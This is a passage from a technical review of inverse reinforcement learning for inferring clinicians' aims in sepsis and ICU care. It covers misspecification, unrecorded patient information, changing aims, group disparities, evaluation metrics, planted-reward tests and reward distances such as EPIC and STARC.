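- Under the optimality model, which Ng and Russell used, clinicians always choose a best treatment. It tolerates no errors.
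- Under the Boltzmann model, which Bayesian IRL uses, clinicians choose better treatments more often. If they in fact choose the best treatment most often but make mistakes in some other pattern, the inferred reward still has the right best treatments. It may rank the rest of the policies wrongly.
- Under the maximum causal entropy model, the only error that is sure to preserve the ranking of policies is a wrong estimate of how consistent clinicians are.

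None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong transition model, even though the Boltzmann model's tolerance for uneven mistakes makes it look reasonably safe for clinicians. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee nearly correct policies, contrary to what they had presumed in 2022. They measured error on a scale from 0, where two rewards rank all policies alike, to 1. However small the mistake in the discount factor or the transition model, they could not rule out an error of 0.5, which makes the two rewards almost unrelated.

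Shaping cancels out only under the discount factor used to construct it. Suppose clinicians discount by 0.98, the analyst assumes 0.99, and the inferred reward includes shaping with a potential of 1,000 for one state. The shaping has no effect at 0.99, but at 0.98 it leaves a bonus of (0.99 − 0.98) × 1,000 = 10 for every arrival in that state. A potential of a million would leave a bonus of 10,000.

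Transition models can have the same problem. Adding 100 to the reward when a treatment works and subtracting 400 when it fails leaves the average reward unchanged if the treatment works 80% of the time. If it really works 75% of the time, the average falls by 25. An error of 5 percentage points in the estimated success rate would not be unusual in Choudhary and colleagues' benchmark, where some transitions are estimated from about 20 observations.

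These worst cases rely on enormous rewards that happen to cancel. Limiting rewards to a small range, as Bovenzi and colleagues did with −1 to 1, excludes the most extreme cases. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the reward could avoid some of their negative results, but only if the true reward satisfies the restriction. The theorems show that IRL lacks certain guarantees, but they don't measure how large its errors usually are. Chan, Critch and Dragan found in experiments that a wrong model of behaviour can cause large errors, which shrink as the model improves.

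A better model of clinicians would therefore help, but it isn't easy to obtain. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews models in which people avoid risk or discount the near future more steeply than the far future. Both seem plausible for clinicians, who may, for example, accept a slightly worse average result to avoid a disaster. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to learn both the model of behaviour and the reward from the same records, because it always allows degenerate solutions. For example, records that fit a clinician who pursues a reward well also fit one who pursues the opposite reward as badly as possible.

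Skalse and Abate also cite Freedman, Shah and Dragan, who found that wrong assumptions about which choices were available can be catastrophic for the inferred reward. Sepsis models usually assume that all 25 treatments were open to the clinician. If a patient's heart failure ruled out a large volume of fluid, the algorithm treats withholding it as the clinician's preference.

### An aim or a limit

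A clinician may withhold a treatment because it conflicts with an aim or because it crosses a limit. Suppose a clinician never gives more than 0.5 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute. This could be a judgement that the harm of a higher dose outweighs the benefit, or it could be a hospital rule. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to infer such limits. It assumes that clinicians maximise a reward r while keeping a cost c within a bound κ:

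maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ κ

Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, applied this to sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. They kept the reward fixed and learned only the cost. The reward for each four-hour window is

r = −0.25 × tanh(SOFA − 6) − 0.2 × (change in SOFA)

so it falls when the score is high or rising. To learn the cost, the researchers needed examples of treatment that breaks the limits, which hospital records don't label. They trained a model to imitate patients and clinicians, then set it an unrealistically high target for the reward and treated the resulting trajectories as violations. A neural network learned to give these a high cost and the recorded trajectories a low one. It also takes the patient's history into account.

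The limits are meant to prevent dangerous doses. An earlier reinforcement learning method recommended more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute of vasopressor in 7.4% of its decisions, versus 2.3% for clinicians. It changed the dose by more than 0.75 between windows in 21% of decisions, versus 2.5% for clinicians. A new policy using the learned cost never recommended a dose or a change that large, and its highest dose was 0.11.

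Fang and colleagues consider this policy safe without being too conservative. But its maximum vasopressor dose is 0.11, at the low end of the 0.1 to 0.2 they describe as typical. Clinicians sometimes gave nearly seven times that maximum or more, so the policy can't be following the clinicians' own limits. The maximum also conflicts with another result. The policy's doses differ from the clinicians' by a root mean square of 1.13, while a policy of never giving the drug differs by 0.32. A policy with a maximum dose of 0.11 could differ by at most 0.43, so the maximum and the 1.13 difference can't describe the same policy in the same units.

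The cost rises with SOFA and lactate, and when blood pressure or heart rate leaves the normal range. This looks more like what clinicians want for their patients than like a limit on treatment. It would be hard for the method to tell the two apart because, for a suitable number λ, a policy that solves the constrained problem is also a best policy for the reward r − λc with no limit. The same records therefore fit both a clinician who wants low SOFA scores within certain limits and one who has no limits but also wants to keep the cost low.

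Fixing the reward removes this ambiguity by assumption, and any mistake in the reward then causes errors in the limits. For instance, because SOFA rises with the vasopressor dose, the reward already penalizes high doses to some extent. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume clinicians are optimal in both pursuing the reward and respecting the limits. To separate an aim from a limit, an analyst would need to see how clinicians respond when circumstances change. If a higher dose became much safer, a clinician who had been weighing harm against benefit would start to use it, while one following a rule would wait until the rule changed.

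## When clinicians see more than the record, differ, or change their aims

The arguments about identifiability assume that the analyst has the same information about the patient as the clinician. In intensive care, clinicians also know things that nobody charted, such as how a patient looks. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues give a simple example of how this can distort IRL's results in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose treatment A is best for patients with low blood pressure and treatment B is best for everyone else. A quarter of patients have low blood pressure, and doctors always choose correctly. If the dataset leaves out blood pressure, patients who look similar in the data get B 75% of the time and A 25% of the time. IRL may then infer that B has the higher reward and that a quarter of the decisions are mistakes. A cluster that mixes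 two kinds of patient causes the same problem, but splitting the cluster can't help if the data don't include blood pressure.

### Missing facts also distort the effects of treatment

A missing fact can distort the transition model too. Suppose A works for 90% of patients with low pressure but only 40% of the others, and B works for 90% of the others. If doctors give A to the patients with low pressure and B to the rest, both treatments have a 90% success rate in the records. If everyone received A, it would work for only about 53%.

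*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) explains that, in general, when an expert acts on an unrecorded fact, an analyst can't recover the expert's full decision rule or how an action's effects depend on that fact. The analyst can learn only an average over the cases in which the expert chose each action. In the example, this average makes A and B look equally effective. A reward that depends only on the patient's recorded state would therefore predict that doctors choose each treatment half the time, instead of 75% and 25% of the time.

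A policy based on a reward inferred from data can perform badly when the data omit something the expert responded to. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a driver who responds when the car in front brakes, but the data don't record the braking. The policy from IRL earns only half the driver's average reward.

Some factors missing from the record are also unknown to the clinician. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats these separately from factors that only the expert can see. For example, a clinician can see that a patient is struggling to breathe even if nobody charts it, but a faulty infusion pump could change both the recorded dose and the patient's blood pressure without the clinician noticing. Benac and colleagues deal only with facts that the clinician knew.

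### Finding the smallest change that explains the decisions

Benac and colleagues use a two-phase method, minimum-perturbation IRL, to ask how much information would have to be missing if the clinicians were acting almost optimally. They don't try to reconstruct the missing facts.

The first phase is ordinary IRL with the maximum causal entropy model. It uses the recorded measurements and treatments to fit one reward for all patients. A neural network learns the value Q of each treatment. A penalty keeps these values consistent with the recorded next states, so the method needs no separate transition model.

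The second phase freezes the shared reward and gives each intensive-care stay its own correction, called a perturbation. For stay n, the reward becomes

r(x,a) = r_shared(x,a) + Σₖ κₖ(x) zₙₖₐ

where x is the recorded state and a is the treatment. The sum runs over a set of points in the space of measurements, called centres. The coefficient zₙₖₐ is the amount that the perturbation adds to the reward for treatment a at centre k. The weight κₖ(x) is 1 when the patient's measurements are exactly at the centre and falls toward 0 with distance. Suppose a stay has a coefficient of +2 for vasopressors at a centre with a MAP of 60. The reward for giving a vasopressor then rises by 2 at the centre, and by about 1.2 at a distance of one bandwidth, the setting that controls how far each correction reaches.

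The algorithm fits coefficients that make the recorded treatments likely, while penalizing large ones. The penalty is the sum of their absolute values, counted once per stay regardless of how many hours the correction applies. A second penalty keeps the network's values for a perturbation of zero close to those from the first phase. Together with the frozen reward, this second penalty should ensure that the perturbations explain only what the recorded measurements could not.

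The main result is the average size of the perturbations needed to explain most decisions. Accuracy is much less informative because, as Benac and colleagues acknowledge, a large enough perturbation could encode a patient's whole treatment sequence and match every decision. Perturbation size is in units of reward and depends on settings such as the bandwidth, so a size of 5 means little without a comparison.

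### Tests with known and unknown gaps

Benac and colleagues first tested the method on problems where they knew what information was missing. In three navigation tasks, an agent must go left or right at certain points, and the correct direction depends on a fact the algorithm isn't given. They also used a cancer simulator with 30 monthly decisions about chemotherapy, and hid some of the measurements. Finally, they applied the method to treatment for low blood pressure in MIMIC-IV.

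| Test | What the algorithm could see | Accuracy, shared reward | Accuracy, with perturbations | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one choice | Position | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two choices, one hidden fact | Position | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two choices, two hidden facts | Position | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer | All but one tissue measurement | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
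| Cancer | Two tissue measurements and time | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer | Time | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All 14 measurements and time | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weakly predictive measurements | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

For navigation, the table gives accuracy only at the points where the agent has to choose a direction. Elsewhere, the shared reward was already more than 99% accurate.

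The navigation results are the best reason to measure the size of the perturbations. In the two navigation tasks with two choices, the shared reward is about equally accurate, but the perturbations are more than twice as large when two facts are missing instead of one. In the cancer and intensive-care tests, perturbation size ranks the settings in the same order as the accuracy of the shared reward, so measuring it adds less.

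Even the navigation result has another possible explanation. When a single fact controls both choices, the agent goes left twice or right twice, so a broad bonus for moving left could explain both. A task where one hidden fact sends the agent left and then right would help show whether size measures missing information or the number of separate corrections to the reward.

None of the tests shows how large a perturbation the method reports when no information is missing. It should be close to zero, but random variation in the expert's decisions might also produce perturbations. Without this baseline, it is hard to say how much of the 5.63 reported for the intensive-care data is due to missing information.

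### What the intensive-care result means

The intensive-care data cover 1,684 stays by adults with a MAP of 65 or below, and about 100,000 hourly decisions. Each decision has four options: no treatment, a vasopressor, a fluid bolus (a dose given quickly), or both. With 30 centres and four options, the method fits 120 coefficients to each stay, about twice the number of decisions in an average stay (about 59). However, the penalty keeps many coefficients near zero.

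Benac and colleagues fit each perturbation to the treatments in a stay and describe no held-out set, so their 89.4% accuracy appears to be measured on those same treatments. They compare it favourably with 50% to 60% for earlier methods on the same task, but the comparison is unfair if those methods had to predict unseen treatments.

The accuracy means little, because the method matches 90.2% of treatments when given only the hour, slightly more than when given every measurement. If the 30 centres were spread evenly over an average stay, they would be about two hours apart, and the perturbation could then work as a treatment timetable for each patient.

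The difference in size is more informative, because adding all the measurements reduces it from 13.66 to 5.63, while adding only weakly predictive ones barely changes it. This suggests that the difference depends on how useful the measurements are for explaining treatment rather than how many there are. The researchers ran each setting once and give no margins of error, but a drop this large is unlikely to be chance.

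Some of the remaining 5.63 may come from facts that are in the database but not in the model, such as the previous treatment, which isn't among the 14 measurements. A vasopressor infusion often runs for many hours, so a bonus for vasopressors in one stay could simply reflect that the patient was already on one. Adding the previous hour's treatment to the state and running the method again would test this. If the figure then fell sharply, much of the information missing from the model would already be in the database.

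### Missing information or mistakes

Another explanation for the blood-pressure example is that B is better for everyone and the doctors err a quarter of the time. Benac and colleagues say that the choice between the explanations depends on whether one trusts the data or the doctors, and they choose to trust the doctors. The method counts any mistakes clinicians do make as missing information. Bovenzi and colleagues made nearly the opposite choice when they removed trajectories that departed from the consensus.

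Treatment records alone can't show which reward clinicians pursue, because different rewards fit the same records depending on how well the analyst assumes clinicians pursue them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that more varied records may not help either. Observing a person in many environments can narrow down the reward if they act optimally, but not necessarily if they make mistakes of an unknown kind.

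Outcomes can provide some of the missing evidence. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) used data on 3,617 patients with bleeding in the digestive tract to test whether emergency physicians use information that a standard risk score leaves out. They paired patients with identical values on all nine inputs to the score, then swapped the physicians' decisions to admit or discharge within each pair. If the physicians had no extra information, swaps should improve the decisions about as often as they worsen them. Among 1,000 pairs, 42 swaps made the decisions less accurate and only 2 made them more accurate, so the physicians were clearly using information outside the score.

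Yet the same physicians were right only 55% of the time, while a rule that admitted patients with a score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time. The physicians admitted 86% of patients and sent home very few who needed care. They probably cared more about not missing a dangerous bleed than about avoiding unnecessary admissions. An analyst who looked only at accuracy would have mistaken this preference for poor judgement and overlooked the extra information.

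This test doesn't carry over directly to sepsis, because Alur and colleagues don't cover decisions that change the outcome, and clinicians give vasopressors hoping to change it. Suppose that, among patients with identical records, those who received a vasopressor survived more often. The clinicians might have picked the patients who would benefit, or the drug might help everybody.

*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) shows what assumptions would make mistakes detectable. The study examines New York judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial, partly by predicting whether they will return to court. Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have returned. If those outcomes could be anything, or if every characteristic of a defendant could affect what the judge wants, no pattern of decisions would prove a mistake. Rambachan therefore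 assumes that some characteristics, such as a record of missed court dates, affect only the judge's prediction. Because judges are assigned to defendants almost at random, the data also put bounds on how many detained defendants would have failed to return. Under these assumptions, at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes.

An intensive-care study could use the duty roster in a similar way. If chance largely decides who is on duty when a patient arrives, different clinicians will see similar mixes of patients, even in characteristics that nobody charts. If two clinicians each treated many patients, and one gave treatment A to 25% of them and the other to 45%, hidden differences between their patients probably couldn't explain the gap. The clinicians would have to differ in what they notice, what they aim for or how often they err, and their patients' outcomes could help narrow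 this down. The study would need data that identify the clinician, and it would have to extend Rambachan's method from a single yes-or-no decision to a series of doses.

Benac and colleagues could run a simpler check without new data by fitting each perturbation to the first half of a stay and using it to predict treatment in the second half. Random slips wouldn't carry over, so accurate predictions would suggest that slips aren't the main explanation. But a lasting fact about the patient and a clinician's bad habit would both carry over, so the check couldn't distinguish between them.

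### Aims that change during a stay

Clinicians could also have different aims for different patients. The perturbation is a change to the reward in one stay, so it would look the same whether the record was missing a fact or the clinician wanted something different for that patient. Some IRL methods assume that aims differ and fit a separate reward to each group of trajectories. *An Offline Time-aware Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Evolving Reward Functions* (Yang, Gao and Chi, 2023) also lets the reward change during a stay, since clinicians may treat a common infection differently from severe shock.

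Their method, THEMES, repeats three steps:

1. It divides each trajectory into segments with similar patterns of measurements, taking account of the uneven gaps between them.
2. It groups the segments by how clinicians treated the patient and learns a policy for each group.
3. It infers a reward from which policies occur in which kinds of segment, and uses this reward to adjust the boundaries between segments.

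The researchers started with 52,919 hospital visits by patients with suspected infection. To find examples of good treatment, they trained 100 models to predict septic shock from the data before the first intervention. They kept patients for whom more than 80% of the models predicted shock but who never developed it. This left 195 trajectories, or 0.4% of the visits. Some of these patients may have avoided shock because of good treatment, but the models may have been wrong about others.

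The model covers only the decision whether to schedule antibiotics, so the results don't directly concern fluids or vasopressors. About 80% of the measurements were missing, and the researchers filled the gaps with earlier or average values. The fitted THEMES model has 11 kinds of segment and three policies. The table compares THEMES with simpler versions on held-out trajectories, with results averaged over ten random splits. AUC measures how well a model ranks the moments when clinicians scheduled antibiotics above the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

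| Method | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for everyone | 74.0% | 0.817 |
| Policies that differ between patients but stay fixed within a stay | 74.8% | 0.807 |
| Segments, with one policy for each kind | 83.6% | 0.869 |
| THEMES without the reward step | 86.5% | 0.904 |
| Full THEMES | 86.7% | 0.905 |

Yang, Gao and Chi take these results as evidence that several changing rewards describe clinicians better than one. But most of the gain comes from dividing the stay into segments. The only step that infers a reward raises accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, well within the variation between splits. It does raise recall (the share of antibiotic decisions that the model identifies) from 78% to 83%. The study also doesn't show the inferred reward, so readers can't tell what aims it attributes to clinicians at each stage.

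The accuracy figures should also be compared with those of a rule that never predicts antibiotics. The reported precision and recall imply that clinicians scheduled antibiotics at about 24% of time steps, so this rule would be right about 76% of the time, slightly more often than the single policy. THEMES beats the rule by about 11 points, compared with 13 over the single policy. THEMES uses the treatments in a segment to match it to a policy, but the researchers don't explain how they match held-out segments, whose treatments the model is supposed to predict.

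Even a real change in policy may not mean a change in aim. In the two-state example, one reward explains why clinicians raise the dose when pressure is low and hold it when pressure is adequate. Something similar could happen with antibiotics. A clinician who has just given a dose won't usually give another an hour later, but the 14 measurements in THEMES don't include earlier antibiotics. A segment in which clinicians rarely schedule antibiotics may therefore be the period after a dose.

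A fairer comparison would give the single-policy method the treatment history and the time since the last dose. If it then predicted as well as THEMES, there would be no need to assume that aims change. The clearest real change of aim in intensive care is from keeping a patient alive to keeping them comfortable. THEMES is unlikely to find this change in these data, because the researchers kept only patients who seemed headed for shock but did not develop it.

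### Differences between groups of patients

Different inferred rewards for men and women, or for Black and White patients, might reveal unfair treatment. *Identifying Disparities in Sepsis Treatment using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a short research abstract, proposed looking for such differences. Jeong, Nayak and colleagues (2024) explain the design in a longer account of the project, *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*. They would learn a policy from one group of patients, apply it to another, and measure how far its recommendations differ from the treatment the second group received. For example, a policy learned from men could estimate what dose a woman would have received if clinicians had treated her like a man with the same measurements.

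The study uses two datasets. One has hourly data over 72 hours for 9,306 patients from MIMIC-IV, all first admitted to the medical intensive care unit. The other has 54,594 patients from Mass General Brigham, a network of 12 hospitals in New England, and includes emergency department care for many of them. The second dataset is valuable because it comes from outside the MIMIC hospital.

So far, however, Jeong and colleagues have reported no IRL results, only how well a simple imitation model predicts treatment. It reaches an AUC of 0.83 for dose levels, and its typical error is 0.68 standard deviations for fluids and 0.41 for vasopressors. They leave the comparison between groups to future work. Even the planned reward is partly their own choice, since it penalises death and a MAP below 60 and rewards a MAP of 60 to 80.

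The paper's evidence of group differences comes from plots of the recorded doses. Women generally received less vasopressor than men, while fluid doses were similar until later in treatment. Dosing patterns also differed between Black and White patients. The plots don't adjust for how ill the patients were. If the doses aren't adjusted for weight either, women's lower average weight could explain part of the difference between women and men.

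The planned comparison would adjust for recorded measurements, but it would also need a baseline, because a policy learned from men will mispredict the treatment of many men as well as many women. Researchers could learn the policy from half of the men and test it on the other half and on the women. Only a larger error for women than for the held-out men would suggest that clinicians treated women differently.

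Extra error still wouldn't show that clinicians had different aims, because the same measurement can mean different things in different groups. For example, *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* compared readings from pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, with blood samples from 24,504 patients hospitalised with COVID-19. The device showed 92% to 96% when true oxygen saturation was below 88% in 18.3% of Black patients, 20.9% of Hispanic patients and 13.0% of White patients. *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*, which used five databases with 87,971 patients, also found that accuracy differed by race and ethnicity.

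Such errors can mislead an analyst who compares inferred rewards. Suppose clinicians also use blood samples and the patient's breathing to judge oxygen levels, and treat everyone with the same true level alike. They would then treat Black patients more aggressively at the same oximeter reading, and an algorithm given only those readings might infer a different aim. Now suppose the clinicians rely entirely on the oximeter. The algorithm would infer the same reward for Black patients as for others, even though more Black patients with dangerously low oxygen would go untreated. Comparing inferred rewards is therefore not a reliable way to tell whether two groups receive equally good care.

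Researchers can't tell a difference in reward from a difference in what staff recorded using treatment records alone. Where both oximeter readings and blood samples exist, they can check whether a group difference disappears when they use the blood samples, which are more accurate, but they can't do this for something nobody measured, such as how ill a patient looked.

Jeong and colleagues also plan to compare treatment before and after changes in the national guidelines. This may be a better use of IRL. Equipment and charting habits probably change little over a few months at the same hospital, so errors in the records should affect both periods about equally, and a sudden change in doses would more likely come from the clinicians. They might have adopted a new aim, such as a lower blood-pressure target, or kept the old one and changed their minds about which treatment achieves it.

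## Testing whether a method can recover a known reward

Comparing the aims of two groups of clinicians only makes sense if the IRL method recovers the right reward. Hospital records can't confirm this, because nobody knows the true reward behind them. Researchers mostly report action matching instead, since they can calculate it from the records alone. A better test is to simulate clinicians who follow a reward the researchers chose, and check whether the method finds it.

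### What action matching misses

Chang and colleagues compared seven models, including plain imitation, on patients with low blood pressure. Each model matched between 72.0% and 74.8% of clinicians' decisions, and the one whose reward rose with lactate scored highest. They warn that a policy can be accurate just because it stays close to a model that imitates clinicians. Action matching also tests a policy only in the patient states that clinicians' treatment led to, although the policy's own choices might lead to others.

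Near misses are another problem. With the AI Clinician's dose levels, recommending 0.23 micrograms of norepinephrine when the clinician gave 0.21 is as wrong as recommending the maximum. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) handles continuous doses by counting a match whenever the two doses are closer than a chosen threshold. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) gives partial credit by distance:

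agreement = 1 − average of |clinician's dose − proposed dose| / highest recorded dose

If the highest recorded dose is 2.0, the near miss scores 0.99, but proposing no drug for a patient who received 0.10 still scores 0.95. One very high dose in the records can therefore make almost any policy look good.

Held-out likelihood is a better measure for IRL. It is the average of log π(a|s) over decisions held out from training, where π(a|s) is the probability the model gave to the clinician's actual choice. Suppose clinicians hold the dose at 70% of reviews. If one model always gives holding a 99% probability and another always gives it 70%, both match 70% of decisions. Their average log-likelihoods are −1.39 and −0.61, so the overconfident model scores much worse.

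*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports a similar quantity, the probability that a policy would choose the clinician's action, alongside ordinary agreement. It treats a low probability as a sign that the clinician chose badly by the policy's standards. This interpretation may suit a treatment recommender, but in IRL the inferred reward is supposed to explain the clinician's choice, so a low probability is evidence against that reward.

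Studies should also report results by dose level. If 800 of 1,000 decisions are for no vasopressor and 50 are for each of four dose levels, always predicting no vasopressor matches 80% of decisions overall but none of the decisions to give the drug. The average match rate across the five levels, counting no vasopressor as one, is 20%. Restricting the test to survivors, as Xu and colleagues do, can make this problem worse, because survivors tend to be less ill and to need fewer difficult decisions.

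Finally, researchers should compare the IRL model with an imitation model on the same patients and features. If the imitation model does as well, inferring a reward has not improved the prediction. Even if the IRL model predicts clearly better, its reward remains in doubt, because no score based only on predicting treatments can rule out the logarithm of the clinicians' policy as the reward.

### Planting a reward

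A planted-reward test avoids this problem because the researchers know the right answer. It has five steps:

1. Choose a reward, such as 1 for each time step with adequate blood pressure.
2. Calculate how clinicians who follow this reward would treat patients in a known transition model.
3. Simulate patients by drawing treatments from that policy and next states from the transition model.
4. Run the IRL method on the simulated states and treatments, without showing it the reward.
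5. Compare the inferred reward with the planted one.

The sepsis benchmark of Choudhary and colleagues would suit this test because all its transition probabilities are available. The artificial patients in the econirl package aren't enough, because their treatments follow an estimate of real clinicians' policy rather than a policy calculated from a known reward. The benchmark includes a reward of 1 for survival, but the clinicians' policy wasn't derived from it, so failing to recover that reward wouldn't show that a method is faulty. The package's developers therefore mark the dataset as having no ground truth. To use it for this test, they would need to replace the clinicians' policy with one calculated from a reward they chose.

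Researchers should then repeat the test with one assumption broken at a time. They could merge clusters before running IRL, remove a measurement that the simulated clinicians used, or give the method a transition model estimated from 20 observations per treatment. It would also help to run each version with both 17,000 and a million simulated patients. Any error that remains with a million patients must come from the method or the broken assumption rather than from too little data.

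Chang and colleagues ran the basic test in a different sepsis simulator, with 1,440 states and eight treatments. They planted two kinds of reward, one a sum of curves for the vital signs and the other a sum of straight lines, and simulated 5,000 patients under the best policy for each. The table shows part of their results. "Total" is the amount of planted reward a policy collects, and "distance" measures how far apart the graphs of the inferred and planted rewards are after rescaling.

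| Planted reward | Discount factor | Inferred reward | Total, learned policy | Total, expert | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curves | 0.9 | Curves | −0.894 | −0.883 | 0.282 |
| Curves | 0.9 | Straight lines | −6.449 | −0.883 | 0.471 |
| Straight lines | 0.9 | Straight lines | 1.698 | 1.708 | 0.016 |
| Straight lines | 0.5 | Straight lines | 0.343 | 0.345 | 0.343 |
| Straight lines | 0.5 | Curves | 0.344 | 0.345 | 0.195 |

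The fourth row is the most worrying because the inferred reward had the correct form and its policy earned more than 99% of the expert's total, yet its slope for glucose was in the wrong direction. With a discount factor of 0.5, the policies of nearly all the models did about equally well, so only comparing the inferred reward with the planted one exposed the mistake.

The test conditions also favored the method, because the simulated experts never made mistakes and the researchers supplied the true transition model. They did test what happens when the reward has the wrong form, as in the second row. *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* also tries to recover an expert's reward weights, partly in simulated medical environments. It assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both treatment and outcome.

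Few of the harder versions seem to have been run on clinical models. Benac and colleagues hid measurements in a cancer simulator, but they measured how large a correction each patient's reward needed, not how far the shared reward was from the true one. For sepsis, there appears to be no published planted-reward test with merged clusters or a deliberately wrong transition model, and no such test on Choudhary and colleagues' benchmark. These tests would be easy to run because they need no patient data beyond the published model. The 1,440-state simulator is better suited to hiding measurements than the benchmark, because its states are combinations of named vital signs, while the benchmark's states are numbered clusters.

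### Measuring the distance between two rewards

The method may return a shaped version of the planted reward, so a fair comparison in the last step of the test has to count the two as equivalent.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first converts each reward R to a standard form that removes shaping:

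C(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

The capital letters stand for states and treatments drawn at random from distributions that the analyst picks. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a set of transitions, and the distance between the rewards is √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

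In the two-state example, suppose the planted reward is 1 whenever the current pressure is adequate. The shaped version uses a potential of 10 for adequate pressure, as before. The third reward in the table is 1 for each recovery and 0 otherwise. The last two columns show the standard forms, with γ = 0.9 and both states equally likely.

| Transition | Planted | Shaped | Recovery only | Standard form, planted and shaped | Standard form, recovery only |
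|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low to low | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.45 | −0.275 |
| Low to adequate | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.275 |
| Adequate to low | 1 | −9 | 0 | −0.45 | 0.225 |
| Adequate to adequate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.225 |

The planted and shaped rewards have identical standard forms, so the EPIC distance between them is 0. A direct comparison would suggest that they conflict, because their raw correlation is −0.71. The recovery-only reward is at an EPIC distance of 0.67 from the planted one, almost as far as an unrelated reward. It has no penalty for a relapse, so a patient who kept relapsing and recovering would earn more than one who stayed well.

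EPIC depends heavily on which transitions the analyst includes. For a maze task, Gleave and colleagues built a misleading reward, identical to the true one except for a large bonus at a place that a good policy never visits. The EPIC distance between the two rewards was 0.00005 over an expert's transitions and 0.397 over a mixture of expert and random behaviour. Transitions from hospital records resemble the expert's, so a comparison based on them could miss a serious error in the reward for states that clinicians successfully avoid.

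Wider coverage can also make a comparison less reliable. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's standard form requires evaluating a learned reward on transitions outside its training data, where its values may be inaccurate. In sepsis, these could include a patient going from severe shock to normal organ function in four hours.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, developed a family of distances that take the transition model into account. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) replaces the reward for each transition by its average over the possible next states, removes shaping, divides by the overall size and then measures the distance. One way to remove shaping is to pick any policy π and calculate

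c(s,a) = E[R(s,a,S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where V is the value of π under R, and the average is over the next states that treatment a could lead to. A STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. STARC therefore ignores changes that keep each treatment's average reward the same, while EPIC can register a difference.

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random decision problems and measured regret, the true reward lost by optimising the wrong one. Regret had a correlation of 0.856 with a STARC distance and 0.778 with EPIC. Computing a STARC distance requires the transition model, which the analyst knows in a planted-reward test. Estimating the distance from samples is less reliable. In a simulated robot arm, the estimate was 0.90 for two equivalent rewards, whose true distance is 0, and 1.38 for an unrelated reward.

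Different rewards can also train equally good policies, even if one is far from the reference reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) measured EPIC distances to a reference reward on two sets of robotics tasks and found almost no correlation with performance (−0.08 and +0.08). However, it used only transitions from a competent policy, which could hide important differences. Researchers who want to know clinicians' aims still need to measure the distance, regardless of how well the policy performs.

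### Changing the environment

Another way to compare two rewards is to change what the treatments do and see whether the rewards still lead to the same decisions. In a sepsis simulator, researchers could make a vasopressor more toxic, find the best policy under the inferred reward, and score that policy with the known reward. A reward that only reproduces past treatment choices should score poorly, because its best policy would keep giving the drug.

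Gleave and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a maze, which they changed by moving a wall. One of the methods they tested was Fu and colleagues' adversarial IRL. Higher scores on the test are better.

| Reward | Policy trained alongside it | New policy, same maze | New policy, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | not applicable | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Adversarial IRL, state only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
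| Adversarial IRL, state and action | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The policies trained alongside the inferred rewards did about as well as one trained on the true reward. New policies trained from scratch on the same rewards did very badly, even before the wall moved. Researchers should therefore judge a reward by training a new policy on it, since the policy trained alongside it may have learned to copy the expert while the reward remained poor. The same check would be worthwhile for the adversarial methods used for low blood pressure, which start from a policy that copies the clinicians.

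Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how errors carry over when a reward inferred in one environment is used in another. The usual approach infers the reward first and then treats it as fixed, so any error in it directly affects the new policy. They instead solve the equations for both environments together, which cancels the direct effect of small errors in the original value equation. They report that experiments in a sepsis simulator supported the theory. The analyst must still fix the average reward in each state under some reference policy. If that choice is wrong, the method will infer the wrong reward, and more accurate estimation won't correct it.

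### How uncertain an inferred reward is

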